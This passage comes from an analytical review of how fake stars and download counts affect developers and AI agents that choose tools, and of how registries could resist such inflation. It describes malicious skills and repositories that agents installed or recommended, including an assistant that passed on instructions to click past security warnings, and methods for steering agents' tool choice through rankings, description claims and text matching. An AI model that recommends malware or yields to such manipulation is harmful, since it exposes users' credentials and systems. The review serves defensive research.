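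The number of victims is unknown and must be far below 1.7 million. Zenity stresses that this figure adds up the install counts of several related skills and does not represent separate users. Several of the skills showed almost 300,000 installs each, which would make sense if many users installed the whole set at once. Zenity also doesn't establish that the installs were real. A script could have produced some of the 2,264 installs that one look-alike had three days after its creation. The case shows that a skill can keep its install count and ranking after it turns malicious, but it doesn't establish that either was genuine.

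Reading the main file of a skill might not have exposed the attack. The malicious command was in a separate installation guide, which the agent was supposed to open only if Paperclip was missing. Some of the skills contained no such command and only referred the agent to another skill that did. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after the attacker added the guide.

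## Whether stars and downloads change what developers install

An inflated star or download count does harm only if somebody installs a tool because of it. Many developers say popularity influences their choices. But in two experiments, researchers added fake stars and downloads to real packages and could not detect any extra users. Neither tested inflation on the scale that attackers use.

### What developers say

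In March 2017, Borges and Tulio Valente emailed 4,370 developers who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred repositories. Of the 777 who answered the relevant question, 73% said they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. About a fifth of those who answered said stars strongly influence the decision, and slightly more described stars as one factor among several. One developer said they notice whether a project has hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of stars, but not the exact count.

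All these people had just used the star button, so they may care more about stars than most developers do. Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, recruited more broadly, through social networks. Of their 115 survey respondents, 30% called a library's popularity highly influential, 59% gave it low or moderate influence, and 10% said it had none. More people rated maturity and stability (62%), documentation (51%) and security (39%) as highly influential.

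Popularity may matter more than the 30% suggests, because developers also use it to judge other qualities. In interviews with 16 developers, most mentioned popularity. One treated a large number of dependents as a sign that a library was stable. Others judged stability partly by whether a library was gaining momentum. Developers like these could have rated stability as highly influential in the survey and popularity as only moderately influential, even though they used popularity to judge stability. Security may matter less in practice than the survey suggests. One interviewee called it important but did not check it when first choosing a library.

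Developers often start choosing a library without looking at its star count. Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb (2024), in *How do people decide?*, interviewed 24 professionals and identified 28 factors in their choices, including popularity. Some asked colleagues before searching online, either to meet a deadline or to save themselves the search. A colleague's recommendation may still depend on popularity if the colleague originally picked the library by its stars.

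More recent work, including *Beyond Stars* (2026), still describes stars and downloads as common grounds for choosing a package. *Beyond Stars* proposes measuring how quickly maintainers update their dependencies instead. But developers may not know how much stars and downloads influence them. *DCI* (2026), which asked ten developers to weight nine factors in trusting a package, describes developers as unsure which factors matter most. According to *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022), an earlier study found that developers generally used any package that did the job, without much rationale.

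A survey could avoid this problem by asking developers to choose between invented packages that differ in stars, downloads, documentation and maintenance. Their choices would show how much weight they give to each. Shen and colleagues suggest this design for future research, but in their own study they changed the numbers on real packages.

### Stars for new Python packages

For their first experiment, Shen and colleagues found 622 packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub repository. They expected popularity to matter most for new packages, since people have little else to judge them by. They randomly chose 100 packages to receive stars and used the other 522 as a control group.

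All 100 packages received stars from people the researchers knew. A random 25, the high-dose group, also received 50 stars each from Baddhi Shop, a seller on the list that He and colleagues later compiled. The shop delivered the stars over a few days, all from accounts created around 20 April. By the end of the treatment, the median package had gained 20 stars in the low-dose group and 69 in the high-dose group, compared with the control group. The high-dose median later fell to 22, probably because GitHub had removed the bought stars.

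The researchers then compared the packages' PyPI downloads, excluding known mirrors and bots. The table gives the difference between each treated group's median and the control median, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals give a rough range for the true effect.

| Date in 2023 | Median downloads, control group | Difference with about 20 extra stars | Difference with about 69 extra stars |
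|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | 44 | +4 (−13 to 21) | +5 (−42 to 52) |
| 20 August | 65 | +14 (−13 to 41) | −2 (−52 to 48) |
| 20 October | 84 | +13 (−35 to 61) | +10 (−50 to 70) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Shen and colleagues also found no increase in forks, pull requests, issues or other GitHub activity, and no sign that the added stars attracted more stars.

However, the intervals are wide compared with the number of downloads. The median control package gained about 0.3 downloads a day, or about 50 from late May to the end of October. Even if the stars had doubled that gain in either group, the result would still have fallen within the October intervals. The experiment is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but not against a smaller one that a publisher would still value.

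One reason for this is that few people visited the packages' pages. Suppose 20 people look at a package's page in a month, and extra stars raise the share who install it from 10% to 20%. The stars would have a strong effect on visitors, but the package would gain only two installs.

The researchers used medians because a single successful package can distort an average. One high-dose package, firebase-functions, had more than 525,000 downloads by the end of October. It is part of Firebase, Google's service for building apps. Two days before the researchers started adding stars, Google had announced Python support for part of that service. The announcement is a much more likely explanation for the downloads than a few dozen stars.

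### A hundred extra downloads each

In the second, far larger experiment, Shen and colleagues drew 50,000 packages at random from PyPI and kept the 23,965 that people had downloaded at least five times. They randomly assigned 4,823 of these to the treatment group. In early June 2023, a script downloaded each treated package 100 times. The median download count in the treatment group rose from about 20 to about 100.

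If a higher count attracts users, the gap between the two groups should keep growing after the script stops. A month later, the median treated package had 75 more downloads than the median control package. The gap was 74, 72 and 74 in the following three months, so it did not grow. (Adding 100 downloads to every treated package should have raised their median by 100, so some of the scripted downloads probably failed or went unrecorded. Shen and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

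The estimate at the median is precise, with a 95% interval for the change in the gap of −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day. The top of that range would add only about 15 downloads over the 145 days the researchers followed. The median control package gained 0.8 downloads a day, so the interval excludes a lasting increase of more than about an eighth.

The estimated effect on mean downloads is almost useless because its interval runs from −2,513 to 4,211 downloads a day. The upper end would amount to about 611,000 extra downloads per package over the whole period. The interval is so wide because a handful of packages are extremely popular. Suppose nine packages have 100 downloads each and the tenth has a million. If the tenth gains 10% for some unrelated reason, the mean rises by 10,000, while the median remains 100. Such changes in the most popular packages would hide any effect of 100 scripted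 downloads on the mean.

The median can also miss an effect limited to a few packages. If the fake downloads had made one treated package in twenty popular and had not affected the others, the median would barely have changed. One success in twenty might be enough for an attacker who publishes many packages.

Many people who considered a package with inflated downloads probably never saw the inflated number, because PyPI's project pages don't show download counts. The result is therefore weak evidence about registries such as npm and ClawHub, which show the count beside the tool. The star experiment changed a number that visitors to GitHub do see, but on too few packages to detect a moderate effect.

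For ethical reasons, both experiments also used small boosts, to avoid seriously misleading users or pushing packages onto GitHub's trending page. Each treated package got a single boost, whereas a real campaign may add thousands of stars or downloads and keep adding more. The experiments took place in 2023, before MCP servers and skills existed and when agents installed far less software on their own. Shen and colleagues warn that agents may scrutinise packages less than the developers in their study did.

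### Real stars that follow fake ones

Observational data seem to show more influence than the experiments do. Shen and colleagues analysed the download histories of 6,620 packages and found that in about 69% of them, past downloads by people helped to predict later ones. But a package that is improving, or that bloggers are writing about, will attract downloads week after week even if nobody looks at the count. The researchers put little weight on this finding because it conflicts with their experiments.

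He and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they examined whether fake stars attract real ones. They used monthly data on the repositories that StarScout had linked to fake star campaigns. For each repository, let *R*(*t*) be the number of real stars it gained in month *t*, and *F*(*t*) the number of suspected fake ones. Let *R*ₐₗₗ(*t*) and *F*ₐₗₗ(*t*) be the totals it had gained by that month. Their main model is a panel regression, which follows many repositories over time:

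log *R*(*t*) = *a* + *b*(*t*) + 0.364 log *R*(*t*−1) + 0.148 log *R*(*t*−2) + 0.097 log *R*ₐₗₗ(*t*−3) + 0.074 log *F*(*t*−1) + 0.029 log *F*(*t*−2) − 0.045 log *F*ₐₗₗ(*t*−3) + error

The term *a* varies by repository and accounts for whatever makes a repository more or less popular throughout the period. The term *b*(*t*) varies by month and accounts for changes that affect all repositories, such as a busy month on GitHub. The other terms relate a repository's new real stars to the stars it gained earlier.

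The model uses logarithms, so each coefficient gives the percentage change in new real stars associated with a 1% change in the earlier number. The table converts the coefficients into the change associated with a doubling of that number when the others stay the same.

| Number that doubles | Coefficient | Change in real stars this month |
|---|---|---|
| Real stars gained last month | 0.364 | +29% |
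| Real stars gained two months ago | 0.148 | +11% |
| All real stars up to three months ago | 0.097 | +7% |
| Fake stars gained last month | 0.074 | +5% |
| Fake stars gained two months ago | 0.029 | +2% |
| All fake stars up to three months ago | −0.045 | −3% |

Buying fake stars for a repository that had none more than doubles its fake-star count. Suppose the repository normally gains 10 real stars a month and its owner buys 100 fake ones. If He and colleagues added 1 to each count before taking logarithms, as researchers often do when some counts are zero, their model predicts about four extra real stars in the following month. From the third month on, the negative coefficient for accumulated fake stars applies, which corresponds to roughly two fewer real stars a month.

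He and colleagues conclude that fake stars may attract some real attention for up to two months and become a liability after that. They fitted ten other versions of the model, varying how many earlier months it included and how it accounted for differences between repositories. The coefficient for last month's fake stars is positive in all ten, and the one for accumulated fake stars is negative in nine. The coefficient for fake stars from two months ago is close to zero in most versions, so the benefit may last only a month.

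These coefficients describe what tends to happen after a repository gains fake stars, which may differ from what the fake stars cause. An owner might buy stars in the month of a product launch, and the launch could bring in real stars over the following weeks. The later decline might then only be interest in the launch fading. He and colleagues also give the example of an inexperienced, short-sighted maintainer who is more likely to buy stars and less likely to build a project that people like. The term *a* accounts for this only if the maintainer's shortcomings have the same effect every month.

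Detection errors could also create a link between fake stars and later real ones. StarScout misses some fake stars, and the model counts those as real. If a seller delivers an order across two consecutive months and StarScout misses some of the second month's stars, the model will record fake stars followed by "real" ones.

Stars also don't measure installs. He and colleagues linked a number of packages to fake star campaigns. The median package had 380 stars, far more than in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, but 77.5% of these packages had no GitHub repository depending on them. This suggests that a few hundred stars do not guarantee adoption, though many packages without fake stars have no dependents either.

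### Why the ClawHub tests turned out differently

Two security researchers' tests on the skill registry ClawHub seemed to show the opposite of what the field experiments found. Fake downloads moved a skill to the top of a list, and strangers then ran it. The results may differ for several reasons.

The ClawHub tests added more than 4,000 and more than 20,000 downloads, compared with 100 per package on PyPI. If many developers notice only whether a number is in the hundreds or the thousands, 69 stars would leave a project in the lowest group. Shen and colleagues tested only two amounts of added stars and one of added downloads, so their results can't show whether people start to respond above some threshold.

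The fake downloads on ClawHub also changed the skill's position in the list. A top position brings in people who would never have seen the tool, while a displayed number can influence only people who have already found it. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept their doses too small to change position. Position may therefore explain much of the difference, even if nobody on ClawHub considered the download count.

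Popularity influences choices in other settings. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up an artificial music market and found that showing download counts made the higher-ranked songs more successful, as Shen and colleagues recount. In later field experiments on four websites, including Kickstarter and Wikipedia, small early endorsements made further success more likely. On a social news site, fake upvotes led real users to rate posts more positively, except for posts about information technology.

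Shen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the stakes, since a bad package can break a developer's software, while a bad song wastes a few minutes of a listener's time. This fits the result for technology posts, whose readers may also have been more inclined to judge the content for themselves.

But how easy something is to judge can't be the whole explanation, because a song is easier to judge than a package. Anyone can tell whether they like a song by listening to it. A developer can easily test whether a package works, but not whether it is safe. Careful developers may therefore resist a high count on a useless package and still install a malicious one that works well. The experiments used ordinary packages, so they don't show how well developers would avoid malicious ones.

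ClawHub users may also have been less careful than developers choosing Python packages, since adding a skill to an agent takes less work than building a package into a program. Some may have let the agent choose the skill.

The difference between these results may be smaller than it looks. The ClawHub tests had no control group, and the field experiments tested only small increases that did not affect rankings. Both sets of results would make sense if first place in a busy registry leads to many more installs, while a modest increase on an obscure page has little effect. Nobody has yet tested the effect of first place with a control group.

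### When a tiny effect is enough

An attacker can profit from an effect far too small for these experiments to detect. Suppose an attacker publishes 100 malicious packages and buys 50 stars for each at ten cents a star, for $500 in total. If the stars bring in one extra victim and the attacker steals $1,000 in cryptocurrency from them, that is twice what the stars cost.

In this example, the average effect is 0.01 extra installs per package. The June interval for the high-dose group ran from 42 fewer downloads to 52 more, so the experiment could not distinguish this effect from zero. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a single organisation adopting a malicious package could matter in practice, and that designing an experiment to detect so small an effect is nearly impossible.

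An average number of installs also doesn't reflect how widely victims vary in value to an attacker. One install may reach a test machine with nothing on it, while another may give the attacker a company's cloud credentials or the power to publish updates to a popular package.

None of this shows that fake stars bring in victims. Criminals keep buying them, but that is weak evidence that the stars work, because at $5 a package an attacker can afford to buy them without knowing whether they do.

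## How AI agents respond to popularity when they choose tools

Fake stars and downloads may affect agents differently than they affected the developers in the field experiments. An agent can read every search result instead of glancing at the largest number, but it learned about software from text that constantly mentions popular projects. Popularity can influence an agent's choice in four ways, some of which are much easier to fake than others.

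| Route | Example | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity from training data | The model uses a well-known library without searching for one | Get a lot of text about the tool into the training data |
| Order of search results | The agent takes the first skill in a list sorted by installs | Inflate the counts behind the ranking |
| Number in the metadata | The agent reads an install count beside each skill | Inflate that count |
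| Claim in the description | The author writes that thousands of developers use the tool | Write the sentence |

An agent first chooses which tools to install, and a registry may show it install counts and stars at that point. Later, it chooses which installed tools to call. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026), the model then sees each tool's server name, tool name, description and parameters (the inputs the tool accepts), but no popularity numbers. Most experiments study which tool a model calls, so they are only indirect evidence about which tool an agent would install.

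### Familiarity from training data

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, on 525 Python tasks. They told the models to use an external library but did not specify which. All eight models relied most on NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

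The researchers call this overuse, but a reference solution is only one way to do a task, and NumPy may have been a sensible choice for some tasks. They also find it striking that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries when over 7,000 Python libraries had more than 100,000 downloads, but the reference solutions used only 34 libraries in total, so there was little need for more.

In a second, more open test, the researchers asked each model 100 times to write the first code for each of five kinds of project. For a database project, seven models used the library SQLAlchemy every time, and the eighth used it 99 times. The models favoured established libraries over competitors whose stars were growing faster. A model's habits therefore reflect what was popular when its training data was written. Buying 5,000 stars today would not make a model more likely to choose an attacker's tool unless the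 agent looks up the current count.

*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) also found that models import well-known libraries. The median library had roughly 5,500 to 8,500 stars, depending on the model. But popular libraries also tend to be older and better documented, and neither study shows which of these qualities led the models to choose them.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated exposure to a service makes a model choose it more often. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a further 3.5 million tokens (pieces of words) filled with information about one online service that identifies the language of a text. The model chose that service in 0.6% of cases before this training, 12.2% a third of the way through and 12.8% by the end. This was about a twentyfold increase, but the final share was still below the 20% that an even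 split among the five equivalent services would have given. The test covered only one model and one service.

Familiarity probably offers some protection, because a package that an attacker published yesterday is not in any model's training data, but attackers can imitate a familiar name. A model's stated preferences don't reliably predict its choices. When Twist and colleagues asked models to rank the best libraries for a project, the rankings only weakly predicted which libraries the same models used in their code.

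### The order of the results

To measure the effect of order, Blankenstein and colleagues assembled ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They gave seven models 100 requests per group and ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service was at the top once. They then calculated

δ = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

where *K* is the number of positions in the list and *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to position *i*. If a model chose the first of five positions 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, δ would be ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. In other words, 40% of its choices would have to move to another position to make the split even.

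The results ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Position affected the models' choices more in groups where no service was a clear favourite.

Models can favor one tool over another even when the two are identical. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools with the same description and parameters. GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first correctly in 76.7% and never used the second correctly.

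Models differ in whether they favour the tool listed first. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose a tool 72 percentage points more often when it came first, a split of about 86% to 14%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time when it had to choose between two neutral listings.

A relevant difference between the tools can cancel the effect of order. For GPT-5.4-nano, the effect disappeared when one of the two tools did not cover the region or language in the request. Li and colleagues asked five models to send an email and copy a second person, which only one of the available tools could do. All five chose that tool even when it came second.

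None of these experiments sorted the tools by popularity. The argument that a high rank attracts agents therefore combines two separate findings, that many registries order tools by popularity counts and that order influences which tool a model picks. The OpenClaw agent that chose Silverfort's test skill for its high search score, which included downloads, may have been an example.

Order could matter a lot for malicious copies of popular skills, because a copy can have the same description as the original. If a registry sorts skills by installs, an attacker could add enough fake installs to put a copy just above the original. If 100 agents then split as the two OpenAI models did, 86 would install the copy and 14 the original. The split in practice could be quite different, because real search results list more than two skills and the publishers' names would differ.

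Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy that an agent's developer could add. A small model first removes the tools that can't do the job, and the program then picks one of the rest at random. In their test, over 99% of the tools that the small model kept were suitable, although it discarded about 11% of the suitable ones. The remedy makes competition between honest providers fairer, but doesn't make the choice safer. If one of five working tools steals passwords, the program will pick it 20% of the time.

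### Claims of popularity in a description

Instead of faking a count, a publisher can write a number in the tool's description. Faghih and colleagues tested this by giving models two tools that were identical except for a sentence in one description claiming a number of GitHub stars or users. They used 258 requests and presented the tools in both orders. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the tool with the claim to correct uses of the tool without it.

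| Claim in the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Over 10,000 stars | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Over 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Over 10 million users | 1.27 | 0.98 |

The claims had a small effect on GPT-4.1 and practically none on Qwen2.5-7B. Larger numbers did not work better, even when the claimed star count rose a hundredfold. GPT-4.1 may have responded to the presence of a claim without weighing its size, or just to the extra text. When another model rewrote descriptions to make them longer, GPT-4.1 used the longer version 1.32 times as often as the original, a slightly larger effect than any popularity claim had.

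Some models are more sensitive to popularity claims. In a larger comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini correctly used, in 58.8% of cases, a tool advertised as having 100,000 users, and in 27.3%, the same tool without the claim. The averages across ten models were 51.8% and 43.6%.

Other claims increased tool use much more than claims of popularity did. Saying that the tool was the best choice for the job made both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it over seven times as often as the original. Saying that its developers were actively maintaining it made GPT-4.1 use it more than four times as often. The models could not check any of these claims.

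Wang tested the vaguer claim that a tool was popular among developers, with no number. It raised the share of trials in which the model chose the tool by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 16 for GPT-5.4-mini. The effect was not statistically significant in a final test on three kinds of application that Wang had set aside. But that test could reliably detect only effects of about 16 to 26 points or more, so it is weak evidence that the claim had no effect. In an earlier exploratory experiment, the same kind of claim changed the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only one point.

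Combining the popularity claim with three other kinds of praise raised the share by about 43 points for both OpenAI models. But praise hardly ever led them to choose a tool that asked for unnecessary access to the user's data. The increase was 3 points for GPT-5.4-nano, and GPT-5.4-mini never chose such a tool. This is only partly reassuring, because the request in that test stated that the tool needed no personal data, and the tool's description openly listed the access it asked for. Real users seldom mention what data a tool needs, and attackers have good reason to hide the access they want.

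*BiasBusters* seems to contradict these results, since Blankenstein and colleagues found little consistent relationship between promotional wording and which services the models chose. The best predictor was how closely a description matched the request in meaning. But they compared existing descriptions of only 50 services, which differed in many ways at once, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of promotional wording.

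Small technical details can also matter more than a claim of popularity. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on tools that differed in one detail at a time. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool's field name suggested an ID number instead of an email address, the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. A popular, honest tool could therefore lose to an unknown one because of an awkward field name.

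An attacker can exploit a model's reliance on matching text without mentioning popularity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, edited a skill's description and ready-made prompts, of the kind people copy from sharing sites, to match each other more closely. Across eight models, this raised the skill's average selection rate from 15.2% to 63.5%. Human reviewers rejected the altered texts in only 2.9% of their judgments. The attack works only if the user has already installed the skill and then uses one of the altered prompts. MPMA, another attack that manipulates model preferences, targets MCP tools.

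### Malicious tools that assistants found by themselves

Attackers have already put malicious tools where agents will find them. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by Island, which makes a secure web browser for businesses, describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. They offered a ZIP file containing SmartLoader, which installs other malware, including a program that steals passwords and active browser sessions. The AI-themed part of the campaign peaked in April 2026, when the attackers created nearly 300 repositories.

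The fake skills and servers also appeared in over 600 listings on public registries, including Glama and LobeHub. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted these listings or the registries had copied them automatically. Some listings reproduced the attackers' installation instructions and the link to the malware.

Island then asked three AI assistants to find tools, without giving them any links. It asked both Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart. Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository from the campaign. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start.

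In Island's test, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was asked for a free skill for writing film-like prompts, with installation instructions. It recommended a harmless repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative, and repeated that repository's instructions to run a downloaded program and click past any security warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository. Island doesn't report how many runs it made, so the test can't show how often each assistant fails.

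Stars probably had little effect on these answers. The Walmart repository had only five, and Island doesn't report that any assistant mentioned stars. A more likely reason is that the repository's name closely matched the request, which would fit the findings in *BiasBusters*. There may also have been few alternatives, since most people don't need a Walmart server.

In this case, paying attention to stars might even have helped. Island gives star counts for six of the campaign's repositories, ranging from 5 to 90. Under the instructions in find-skills, an agent should be sceptical of anything with fewer than 100 stars, so it would have had reason to doubt all six. One of them, with 63 stars, imitated a collection of Claude skills that had more than 67,000. But an attacker could defeat this protection by buying the missing stars for a few dollars.

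Island measured more than 14 million downloads of files from about 200 of the repositories, an average of roughly 70,000 each, but doesn't say how many of these were by people. An agent that looked at downloads instead of stars could have concluded that some of the repositories had many users.

### Whether assistants look at stronger evidence

Popularity would matter less if agents checked who made a piece of software before installing it. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) measured how often they do. Before running any trials, Shan deposited the hypothesis, design and analysis plan in a restricted archive, to be opened when the paper came out. A dated plan makes it hard for a researcher to choose the most interesting comparison afterwards.

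The study used six real research projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each. One copy was unmodified, and four had one added signal each:

- a list of the software's components, known as a software bill of materials
- a cryptographic signature on the release
- a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the software
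- a file declaring the project's official channels

Two more copies had a signature or an attestation from the wrong issuer, as a forged release might. Another copy had all four valid signals, and the last copy had descriptive files that contradicted one another.

Shan then gave three models a copy and asked them to install it: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which ran on Shan's own computer. Each model worked in two harnesses, the programs that carry out its commands. One ran commands directly, and the other first asked for approval, which a script always granted. Shan judged the models' behavior from logs of the files they opened and the commands they ran, not from the models' own accounts.

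The models opened one of the signals before installing the software or ending the session in 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), and they never ran a command to verify one. All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, which did this in 2.5% of its 360 trials. In three of the nine, it ran out of turns or produced unreadable output before it installed anything.

The models opened a signal in only 8 of the 1,344 trials in which Shan had added one. The ninth case involved a copy with contradictory files. No model opened a signal in the unmodified copies, because none had been added. Forged signals made no visible difference, because a model can discover a forgery only by verifying the signal.

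More capable models did no better in a smaller set of trials. Claude Fable 5 opened no signals in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened none in 72, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 opened one in 72. With only 50 trials, Fable 5's true rate could still be as high as 7%. Fable 5 did no more checking than Sonnet 5, although it cost about $1.00 per trial, ten times as much.

Several features of the study may have made checking less likely. The user had already supplied the software, so a model could reasonably assume that the user trusted its source. Each harness used a single prompt, and a different one might have encouraged more caution. The trials ran without internet access, so the models couldn't look up public records of signatures. Qwen2.5-Coder finished after about two turns on average and never explored the project enough to find a signal. All nine cases came from two of the six projects, so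 it is hard to generalise to other software.

Shan concludes that the harness should verify software automatically before every installation, because neither the models nor the approval step led to any verification. The study did not test such a harness, show the models any popularity numbers, or ask them to choose between tools. It is evidence that agents overlook stronger signals when left to themselves, but not that they rely on popularity instead.

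### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only the star or download count that a registry shows to an agent. The closest is Faghih and colleagues' test of stars claimed in a publisher's description. A model might reasonably discount such a claim but rely on a count from the registry.

Two other results involve ratings but don't show how agents respond to popularity. Wang added a three-star rating to some listings, which made all five models choose those tools less often. But the rating identified the provider as a commercial partner, so it disclosed advertising rather than measuring popularity. Wang also cites research in which ratings changed what web-shopping agents bought. This suggests that agents can respond to such numbers, but customer ratings describe satisfaction with a product, which star and install counts don't.

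The experiment would need to separate the effect of seeing an install count from the effect of the count on the order of the list. Random assignment would work, as it did in the field experiments by Shen and colleagues. A researcher could build a simulated registry of harmless skills, assign each skill a random install count, and show each agent one of four versions of the registry.

| | Skills in random order | Skills sorted by install count |
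|---|---|---|
| Install counts hidden | Neither effect | Effect of order |
| Install counts shown | Effect of the number | Both effects together |

The skills would need equivalent descriptions, each shown equally often with a high and a low count. Some listings should show an irrelevant number, such as a catalogue number, to test whether the agent responds to popularity or just to larger numbers. Half of the agents could also receive a rule like the one in find-skills, to show how much of the effect comes from the instructions rather than the model.

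For the analysis, the researcher could adapt the statistical model that Li and colleagues used for descriptions and parameters. The probability that the agent chooses skill *i* would be

P(*i*) = exp(*a*ᵢ + *b* log(1 + *n*ᵢ) + *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ + *b* log(1 + *n*ⱼ) + *c*ⱼ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the install count shown for the skill, *a*ᵢ is the appeal of its description, and *c*ᵢ is the effect of its position in the list. The sum covers all the skills in the list. If *b* is 0, the install count makes no difference. If *b* is 0.2, a skill with 1,000 installs is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as an otherwise equal skill with 10, so an agent choosing between just those two would pick the first about 71% of the time.

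This experiment would be much easier to run than one on people, because an agent can make as many choices as the researcher can pay for, with no wait for developers to visit a package's page. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% between two skills would require about 784 independent choices. Shan ran 914 trials on commercially hosted models for about $100. The experiment would need many different requests and skills, because hundreds of repeats of one request would not be independent.

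Having agents choose between equally safe skills would test whether they follow popularity, but not whether popularity makes them less careful. To test that too, the researcher could hide a harmless but suspicious-looking command in some of the skills and again assign the install counts at random. The logs would show whether agents open a skill's files less often when its count is high, and whether they still install the skill after reading the command.

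## How registries could make popularity counts harder to fake

How hard a popularity count is to fake depends on what the registry counts. npm counts every request for a file, so faking its count takes almost no effort. A registry could instead ignore repeated requests, or count only logged-in users, accounts with a history, or people who keep using the tool. Each restriction makes faking harder but also leaves out some real users.

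### The price of 5,000 fake installs

Suppose an attacker wants a new skill to show 5,000 installs. Renting a network address for a day costs one cent. A new account costs ten cents, the lowest price He and colleagues found for a star, which also takes one account to deliver. An account that is at least a year old and has a record of other activity costs $2, and making it look as though its owner uses the skill costs one cent a week. All the prices except the ten cents are invented for this example.

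| What the registry counts | What the attacker needs | Cost | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | One laptop | Almost nothing | 18 minutes |
| One request per address per day | 5,000 addresses for a day | $50 | Less than a day |
| One install per logged-in account | 5,000 new accounts | $500 | Less than a day |
| One install per established account | 5,000 older accounts | $10,000 | Less than a day |
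| Established accounts that use the skill for 12 weeks | The same accounts, plus 12 weeks of simulated use | $10,600 | 12 weeks |

The 18-minute figure is based on the speed of the office laptop in Tenable's test of npm. The cost in the second row depends heavily on the time window. If the registry counts each address once an hour instead of once a day, each rented address can add 24 installs a day, and the cost falls from $50 to about $2.

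The $10,000 figure may be too high, because a seller can use the same account for many customers. If an account costs *p* and serves *k* customers before the registry bans it, each fake install costs *p*/*k*. When *k* is 20, a $2 account costs ten cents per install, the same as a new account, so requiring older accounts doesn't make fake installs more expensive.

The registry therefore also needs to lower *k* by catching reused accounts early. StarScout, the detection program that He and colleagues built, looks for groups of accounts that have at least ten repositories in common. A seller who retired every account after nine orders would never match that pattern and would pay about 22 cents per install, or $1,100 for 5,000.

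Stricter rules also lower every skill's count. If only a tenth of real users have an established account and keep using a skill for 12 weeks, a skill that used to show 5,000 installs will show 500. An attacker then needs only 500 fake installs to match it, which costs $1,060 under the last rule. A thief who expects to steal $1,000 from each victim would recover that cost by the second victim.

Requiring continued use makes attackers wait much longer, though it adds little to the cost of faking a count. Most of the repositories in fake star campaigns were active for less than ten days, so their owners would have to change their methods substantially. A patient attacker could still keep the skill harmless for 12 weeks, then add the malware.

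### What honest users give up

Ignoring repeated requests burdens honest users the least. The registry has to store which addresses fetched which tool, but only until the time window ends. It could also scramble the addresses with a secret key and delete the key every day. The main drawback is that addresses don't match people one to one, since everyone in an office may share an address and a phone may use several in a day.

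Requiring a login is a bigger step, because the registry would then hold a list of who installed what. Someone who stole that list could see which companies run a server with a known weakness. Build machines would also need credentials, which can leak. If people could still install without logging in, the count would exclude them, and tools that appeal to privacy-minded users would look less popular than they are.

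A rule that counts only established accounts leaves out beginners. A skill that teaches programming might have thousands of students, almost none of whom would be counted. The rule also gives people a reason to use one account for everything, when they might prefer to keep work and private projects separate.

Measuring continued use requires the most information, since the tool or the agent has to report to the registry repeatedly. It suits a calendar skill that people use every day, but not one that fills in an annual tax return. A new tool would show zero for its first 12 weeks, however good it was, while older tools kept the top rankings and the new users those attract. The registry could reduce this disadvantage by marking the tool as too new to measure, or by ranking it only against others of the same age.

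These burdens affect safety as well as fairness. By Spence's argument, a count separates good tools from bad ones only if good tools can acquire it more easily. A rule that shuts out most honest newcomers but only a few well-funded attackers makes the count less informative.

### Why free accounts defeat simple counting

Counting accounts instead of requests works only if it is hard for one party to control many accounts. Security researchers call accounts Sybil accounts when one party controls many of them and presents them as independent people. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority, attacks using such accounts are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

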